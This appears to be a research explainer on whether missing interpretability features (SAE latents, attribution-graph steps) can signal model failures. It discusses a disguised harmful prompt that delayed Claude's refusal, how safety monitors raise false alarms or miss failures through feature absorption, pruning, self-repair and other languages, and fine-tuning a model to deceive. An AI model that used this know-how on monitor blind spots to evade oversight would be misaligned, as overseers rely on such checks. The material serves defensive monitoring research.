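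With the disguised prompt, the model had no opportunity to refuse while it was still spelling out the hidden word, but it went on to answer even after the word appeared in its response. Lindsey and colleagues looked for features related to harmful requests or refusals at that point and found two plausible ones. These were active at only about 30% and 10% of their peak levels on the direct request, so an alarm triggered only by zero activity would have missed both.

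According to the researchers, features for the item and for a request for instructions were both active, but the attention heads had not combined them. The features for the whole request became active only when the model restated the request in its own words, reaching roughly 80% of their level on the direct request. By then the model had started a sentence. It had only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse, and it mostly kept going until the sentence ended.

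To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated one of the missing whole-request features at the word the model had just spelled out. This activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. When they instead activated features that respond to the same word in more general contexts, the chance of an immediate refusal stayed at or below 6% at every strength they tried. A stronger signal about the item alone was therefore not enough, which fits the idea that the missing part was the combination.

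One weakness of the test is that it set the feature to ten times the level the feature later reached naturally. The test shows that a very strong signal can trigger a refusal, but it is less clear that the feature would have done so at its normal level.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes, describes a similar prompt that complicates the explanation. This prompt disguises the same word in a different way. The researchers expected the model to refuse it a little less readily than the direct request. The model seemed to refuse it more often, although they found no active features for the request as a whole.

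| Prompt | Features for the whole request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Active | Refused at once |
| First disguise | Inactive until the model restated the request | Began to answer, then refused |
| Second disguise | None found | Refused at once |

Features for the item seemed to activate the harmful-request features directly, but that can't be the full explanation, because one of the item features was even more active on a harmless question that the model answered. When the researchers tried to trace the harmful-request features further back, they mostly found error nodes. They speculate that the second disguise resembles attacks the model learned to refuse in training, but have no direct evidence.

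Inactive whole-request features therefore don't reliably predict that the model will fail to refuse. They don't indicate a problem on ordinary prompts either, since most of those don't ask for anything dangerous. A monitor could check for cases where features for the item and for a request for instructions are active but features for the whole request are not. However, a user who asked how to *detect* the item would probably produce the same pattern, and the model is right to answer that question.

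The features' labels can be wrong too. One feature that seemed to be about making the item responded more strongly to a username containing the word. It had looked more specific than it was because the published examples came from too narrow a collection of text. Someone who chose an expected feature from such examples might monitor the wrong thing.

Even so, the evidence for a missing step is stronger here than in the calculator example. Lindsey and colleagues identified features that should have been active, found that related features were only weakly active, and changed the outcome by activating one of the missing features. In the calculator case, they named no feature that should have been active, so they could not run the same test.

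Neither report gives an error rate, and the researchers had clues that an operator might lack. They write that they had a clear guess about the result before they analysed the calculator example, and in the other case they could see from the response that the refusal came late.

### Why attribution graphs handle absence badly

An attribution graph contains only features that were active. This keeps it manageable, because only about a hundred of the replacement model's features are active at each token, out of 30 million in the case of Claude 3.5 Haiku. But it also means the graph can't show why a feature stayed inactive.

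The arithmetic behind the graph makes this clear. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the influence of one feature on another as

influence = activation of the first feature × weight of the connection

An inactive feature has zero activation, so its influence on everything else is also zero. The graph therefore can't show what an expected feature would have contributed.

Suppressed features are missing from the graph for a different reason. Suppose a refusal feature receives +4 from one active feature and −5 from another. The total is −1, which is below the feature's threshold, so its activation is zero and it doesn't appear in the graph. The −5 connection that kept it inactive is also missing, because the feature it points to isn't there.

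Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand if they already suspect that it matters. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this gives up much of the method's appeal, which is the ability to explore a model without a hypothesis.

Another option is to compare two similar prompts and look at features that are active on at least one of them. The researchers used this approach to find the "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. In the refusal case, the direct request served as a similar comparison and showed which features to expect. The cosine problem had no equally good comparison, because a square root is a different calculation and there may be no similar cosine that the model computes properly.

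Ameisen and colleagues also suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones switch on. This should find features that something else is suppressing. It probably wouldn't have found the whole-request features in the refusal case, because they seem to have lacked an input, which removing other features can't supply.

Attribution graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved or why other information didn't. In the refusal case, the suspected failure was in the attention heads, so the graph left out the most important part. The test produced a refusal only when the researchers let the attention change in response.

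Disguised text is also particularly hard to trace. In another example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a scrambled-text request for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features.

The joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath still lists this as an open problem. Attribution graphs explain why a model behaved as it did on a prompt, but not why it didn't behave differently.

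### What later tools have changed

The biggest improvement is in explaining attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits an attention head's score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two words involved. If three features are active at one word and two at the other, there are six pairs, and each can raise or lower the score. Some smaller terms cover what the features leave out.

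In principle, this method could show why the attention heads in the refusal case didn't bring the two pieces of the request together, but the published examples cover simpler tasks, such as multiple-choice questions. More attention to one word also means less for the others, so a full explanation has to cover the words that received little attention. The method calculates negative contributions for those words, but someone still has to find the important ones by hand.

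In one of the examples, a user asked whether 18 + 5 = 23. The model correctly answered "Yes", but Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it had first added 18 and 5. Some attention heads seem to have checked whether the numbers fitted a sequence that goes up in fives. A monitor that treated a missing addition as an alarm would have flagged this correct answer.

Researchers have also extended attribution graphs to image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses negative connections to find features that suppress a competing concept, and distinguishes this suppression from a lack of activity. Replacing one concept with another required changing both the features that were present and those suppressing the alternative. The method helps with suppressed features, but not with a feature that never received its input.

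Lindsey and colleagues had wondered whether unfaithful reasoning leaves a recognisable pattern in the graph across prompts. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) tests a related idea by training a classifier to predict whether each step of a model's written reasoning is correct from the structure of that step's graph. The classifier can use unusual connections as well as missing ones, so its predictions may not rely purely on absence. A correct step can also misrepresent how the model got its answer.

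Anthropic's priorities have changed since 2025, and Lindsey writes that the team now puts less effort into complete accounts of a model's mechanisms and more into finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Its newer tools include the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a list of words. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens can reveal intermediate steps that never appear in the response. For instance, it showed "halfway" and "done" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five.

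A word's absence from this list is still weak evidence that the model skipped a step. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, which should make its empty readings more informative. But models can draw many simple inferences without using the representations that the lens reads, so both versions could miss a routine step.

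## Harmless reasons for an expected feature to stay silent

An SAE can miss a feature that is present, so a monitor may raise an alarm over a silent latent even though the model is working normally. Changes to the model, redundant components and unusual but harmless inputs can also cause false alarms. Operators therefore need a way to distinguish these from real problems.

### Features that disappear into more specific ones

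Gemma 2 2B can correctly give the first letter of "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used SAEs to study how the model represents first letters. In an early layer, one latent was active on most words starting with S, so it looked like a "starts with S" feature. But it was silent on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead.

Feature absorption can keep a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent silent even when the feature it represents is present. It happens when a specific feature always comes with a general one, as the word "short" always comes with an initial S. The SAE could use two latents for the word, one for each feature. But training penalizes activity, so the SAE learns a "short" latent that also represents the initial S, and the general latent stays silent on that word.

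Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with one general feature, present on 25% of inputs, and three rarer features, each present on 5%. The SAE learned one clean latent for each feature when the features appeared independently. But when one of the rarer features appeared only alongside the general one, the general latent went silent whenever that rarer feature was present.

A short calculation shows why training favours this. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If only the general feature is present, its latent reads 1. If both are present, the general latent reads 1 − δ and the specific latent reads 1. The specific latent also supplies the missing share δ of the general feature, so the SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly whatever the value of δ. If a share *p* of inputs contain both features and a share *q* contain only the general one, the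 average total activity is

*p*(2 − δ) + *q*

In the toy model, *p* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.20, so the average falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. Training penalises total activity, which pushes δ towards 1.

Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers varied the strength of the general feature, its latent sometimes stayed weakly active:

| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
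|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

In the second row, the general feature is fully present but its latent reads only 0.22, so an alarm for readings below 0.5 would go off.

The same could happen with a feature that matters for safety. Suppose a monitor flags any request for instructions on which the latent for "this is a request for instructions" is inactive, but the SAE also has a latent for recipe requests. If the recipe latent absorbs the general one, the general latent will not activate when someone asks how to bake bread, and the monitor will flag a harmless request.

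Chanin and colleagues showed how to tell absorption from a real loss. They trained a probe for "starts with S" on the model's activations, and it correctly classified "short". They then switched off one latent at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the right letter fell. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed only the part of that latent that pointed in the probe's direction, the effect disappeared. So the model still had and used the information about the letter, but in a different latent.

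### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. TopK SAEs don't penalize total activity, but they showed absorption too, because it frees a place for another latent.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) reports full absorption scores for several models on the first-letter task. The score is roughly the share of words on which the general latent is completely silent and another latent carries its information. It averaged 7.5% in Gemma 2 2B, rising from 3.5% in the early layers to 13.7% in the late ones, and 6.5% in Gemma 2 9B. In Mistral 7B it was 41.5%, although this figure covers only three layers.

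If a feature is silent on 7.5% of normal inputs, the likelihood ratio of its silence is at most about 13, and at 41.5% it is at most 2.4. These rates are for first-letter features, but they could be quite different for the features a safety monitor would use. Chanin and colleagues also think their measure underestimates absorption, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the information.

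*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to cover both and compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs. The Matryoshka SAE did best on absorption. It has to rebuild the activations several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include it. The small group has no room for a "short" latent, so a general "starts with S" latent is more useful there. Matryoshka SAEs rebuild the activations slightly less accurately than other designs, so a developer who chose an SAE by accuracy alone would probably pick one that is worse for detecting absence.

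A monitor that uses a latent's highest activation over a passage has some protection against false alarms, since the general latent may be silent on one word and active on the next. This doesn't help if the feature normally appears at only one position, such as the last word of a name.

### How often SAEs miss a feature

Absorption is only one reason a latent can miss its feature. To count misses from all causes, researchers need to know which features are present, and nobody knows this for certain in a language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations and compared each latent with the feature it matched best.

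The most important measure for an absence signal is recall, the share of cases with the feature present in which the latent is active. A recall of 0.90 means that the latent is wrongly silent 10% of the time. Precision is the share of the latent's active cases in which the feature is really there. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best SAE, again a Matryoshka, had an F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974, with a recall of 0.968, so they still missed about 3% of cases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set each probe's threshold to give the highest F1. Someone building an absence signal could lower the threshold to miss fewer cases, but the probe would then sometimes fire when the feature was absent.

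SAEs with more latents active at once had higher recall and lower precision. Favouring recall makes sense for an absence signal, because every miss on a normal input can cause a false alarm. But if precision is too low, the latent will often be active when its feature is absent, and the monitor may fail to detect a real absence.

The artificial features are simple directions, which SAEs are designed to find, so a more complicated representation can't explain the misses. However, the SAEs had fewer latents than there were features, which forces some latents to mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this deliberately because SAEs for real models probably also have too few latents.

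When an SAE latent is silent, an operator can run a probe for the same feature on the same activations. If the probe detects the feature, the SAE probably missed it. Training the probe requires labelled examples, but only of an ordinary property, such as whether a text asks for instructions.

### Changes to the model

Developers often modify a model after someone has trained an SAE on it. One common change is pruning, which makes a model cheaper to run by setting many of its weights to zero. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half the weights in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. The original SAEs still worked on the pruned models, though slightly less well than SAEs trained on those models.

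That is encouraging, but an average can hide the failure of individual latents. The 2026 study by Gupte and colleagues points out that an overall score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of latents behaving incorrectly. It also explains why some kinds of pruning do more harm than others. If *x* is a layer's input and Δ*W* is the change in its weights, the disturbance is

disturbance = average of ‖Δ*W* · *x*‖²

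Removing a small weight can do a lot of damage if it multiplies an input that is usually large. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights regardless of their inputs. Two newer methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, take the inputs into account.

The table gives results for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, with half the model's weights removed and the SAE unchanged. The first row measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The last two rows measure whether switching off a few latents still removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, and whether it still disrupts one concept without affecting others, respectively. Higher is better except for absorption.

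| Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Full absorption | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| Removing an association | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Disrupting one concept | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning barely changed the first score but cut the last two by more than half. Absorption rose only from 5.9% to 7.3% with magnitude pruning and fell slightly with Wanda. Pruning therefore seems to affect what latents do more than whether they wrongly go silent. But the absorption score counts a silent latent only if another latent has taken over its information, so it would miss latents that had stopped working.

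The pruned model was also badly damaged. Its next-token predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 212 equally likely tokens after pruning with Wanda, and 141 after pruning with SparseGPT. Some features in such a model may be silent because the model has lost an ability, in which case the alarm would be correct.

There is less evidence about fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on new data. In *Cyclic Ablation*, a small study of DistilGPT-2, which has only 82 million parameters, Kapelko (2025) fine-tuned the model on false statements for a few passes through the data. Blocking the same latents as before then made the model's predictions much worse, apparently because those latents no longer represented the same things.

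Other models seem to change less. Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs trained on a model before its chat training to find latents for known and unknown names, and these latents still affected the chat model's refusals. The type of training probably matters a lot, since Kapelko trained a very small model on only falsehoods.

Developers can also train a model in ways that alter the activity a monitor reads, whether or not its behaviour improves.

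After any change to the model, the developer can run the old trusted inputs through the new version. If an expected feature is now silent on inputs that the model still handles well, the SAE or the baseline is out of date. The developer has to check each expected feature separately, because the overall scores can look fine even when one feature has gone silent. The developer could also use a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two versions of a model at once, which can show what changed between them. But each new version would need a new crosscoder.

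### Other components that do the same job

Sometimes the component really is inactive, but another part of the model performs its function. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the effect on the score for the correct next token. If nothing else in the model changed, the score would fall by exactly as much as the head had contributed to it directly. They define self-repair as the difference:

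self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so other parts of the model have compensated for 60% of the head's contribution.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied a lot from one token to the next, even for the same head. Removing a useful head occasionally improved the model's prediction.

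Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from a step that divides the final activations by their overall size. Removing a head tends to make the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if this step makes everything 2% larger, the score rises to 14.79, so the net fall is 0.21 instead of 0.5. Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less once the head is gone.

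These experiments disabled components deliberately, so they don't show how often a component goes silent on its own while others perform its function. But the case reports include possible examples. Claude correctly confirmed that 18 + 5 = 23 without any clear sign of adding the numbers, and it refused a disguised request although the features for the whole request were inactive.

An operator can check whether a function has survived by looking further along the circuit. If the expected feature is silent but the features it normally activates are at their usual level, the model has probably activated them by another route. If they are silent too, a real failure is more likely. The check isn't conclusive, because a later feature can be active for the wrong reason. For example, a model that guesses a number may activate the same features for that number as one that calculates it.

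Kapelko's main experiment shows that a function can also return through further training. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko removed up to 50 latents that were more active on deceptive statements than on truthful ones, then fine-tuned the model on deceptive statements. A score for deception fell after each removal and recovered during fine-tuning. Over the ten cycles, the model got steadily worse at predicting ordinary text.

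The function returned only after the model had been taught to deceive again, so this isn't self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's sense. The score also measured the activity of latents rather than the number of false answers, and Kapelko didn't compare the results with removing random latents. But the experiment does show that a fixed list of latents can miss a function that has moved. At first, the score could be misleadingly low because the function had moved to latents that Kapelko had already removed and no longer counted as a threat.

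### Other languages and scripts

An input can also silence a feature when nothing is wrong with the model or the SAE. In an image, part of a familiar object may be hidden. In text, the most obvious example is a switch to another language, since researchers usually choose and label features using English.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Switching alphabets changes neither the words nor the meaning. Karne ran Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with reworded versions, and compared the latents active at the last token. The table gives their overlap, calculated with the same formula Long and colleagues used.

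| What differs between the texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet only (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

Many latents therefore respond to meaning. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) also found that changing the alphabet of a Serbian sentence affected its features less than rewording it did, and that the features for the two alphabets overlapped more in larger models.

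Individual latents were less dependable. Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described the sentences' content. These latents failed to activate on the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. The gap grew in later layers, and the labels gave no indication of it.

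The factor of four is probably too high as a general estimate, because Karne chose the latents for being active in English and Russian. The SAEs also had only 10 to 20 latents active at once, which tends to give low recall. Even so, a feature that is silent on 5% of normal English inputs could be silent on 20% of Serbian ones, which would cut the highest possible likelihood ratio from 20 to 5.

Features can also weaken without going silent. In *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) translated English phrases that strongly activated latents in Gemma 2 2B into nine other languages. Activations in languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Malayalam, were up to 26% lower than in better-represented languages. Machine translation errors may explain part of the gap.

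A monitor calibrated on English can raise many false alarms in another language. Suppose a feature averages 10 on normal English inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm goes off below 8. If readings follow a bell curve, about 2% of normal English inputs will trigger it. In a language where the average is 26% lower, at 7.4, and the standard deviation is the same, about 73% of normal inputs will trigger it.

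Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the name latents that Ferrando and colleagues found in English are also active in Arabic. Sin and colleagues didn't include Arabic, and Karne's results for Serbian and Russian can't tell us whether they are. A fair test would use only names that the model answers questions about correctly in both languages, because a model might correctly say where the Eiffel Tower is when asked in English but not in Arabic. An inactive "known name" latent in Arabic would then be a correct warning.

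The same problem affects safety features. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested harmful requests in four African languages, some translated literally and others phrased as local speakers would say them. The internal direction linked to refusal in English didn't carry over fully to the local phrasing. If the model also complies with such requests, a silent refusal feature reflects a real failure to recognise harm. An operator therefore can't dismiss the silence just because the input is in an unusual language, without checking how the model behaves in it.

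### Checking a silence before acting on it

Nobody seems to have tested a full set of checks on an absence signal, but research on SAEs and circuits supports several of the individual checks.

The easiest way to avoid these false alarms is to monitor more than one feature. For absorption, these should include the specific latents that might take over from the general one, so that the monitor raises an alarm only if both "starts with S" and "short" are silent. Chanin and colleagues warn that covering a concept completely may take many more latents than people expect. With a longer list, the monitor would also catch fewer real problems.

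The features should come from different parts of the model to guard against other causes of silence. Two latents from the same SAE may seem independent on English text, but both may go silent when the language changes or the developer retrains the model.

A dense probe, which reads all the activations in a layer directly, provides a partly independent check. The probe and the latent will probably miss some of the same cases, because a weakly present feature is hard for either to detect. The probe may also give wrong results in languages it wasn't trained on, so its training examples should cover the languages users write in.

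The probe can show that information is present but not that the model is using it. Mallen and colleagues' models still represented the right answer while giving a wrong one. A high probe reading is therefore good evidence that the SAE missed something, but weaker evidence that the model is working properly.

Separate baselines for different kinds of input would prevent many of the false alarms caused by language. The monitor could identify the language from the model's activity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found features specific to single languages, mostly in the middle and late layers. They used these features to identify languages about as accurately as fastText, a standard tool.

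Using a separate baseline for each language and type of task requires more trusted data. At Gao's minimum of 59 normal cases per baseline, 20 languages and three types of task would need 3,540 cases. The model also has to handle those cases well, or its failures in a language will be counted as normal.

The strongest check is to restore the missing activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Lindsey and colleagues activated a missing feature for a harmful request, Claude could refuse immediately, which suggested that the feature's inactivity had mattered. Restoring a feature should make little difference if another latent had absorbed it or another component had performed the same function.

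The researcher should restore the feature only to its normal level, because activating it too strongly can change the model's behaviour even if the feature's silence was harmless. Adding an unrelated feature at the same strength would show how much any disturbance changes the output. If restoring the feature has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. When Chanin and colleagues changed first-letter latents to make Gemma give a different letter, the change worked completely on some words and had no effect on others, even with the best SAEs. Intervening also requires running the model again, so it is better suited to investigating alarms than to checking every input.
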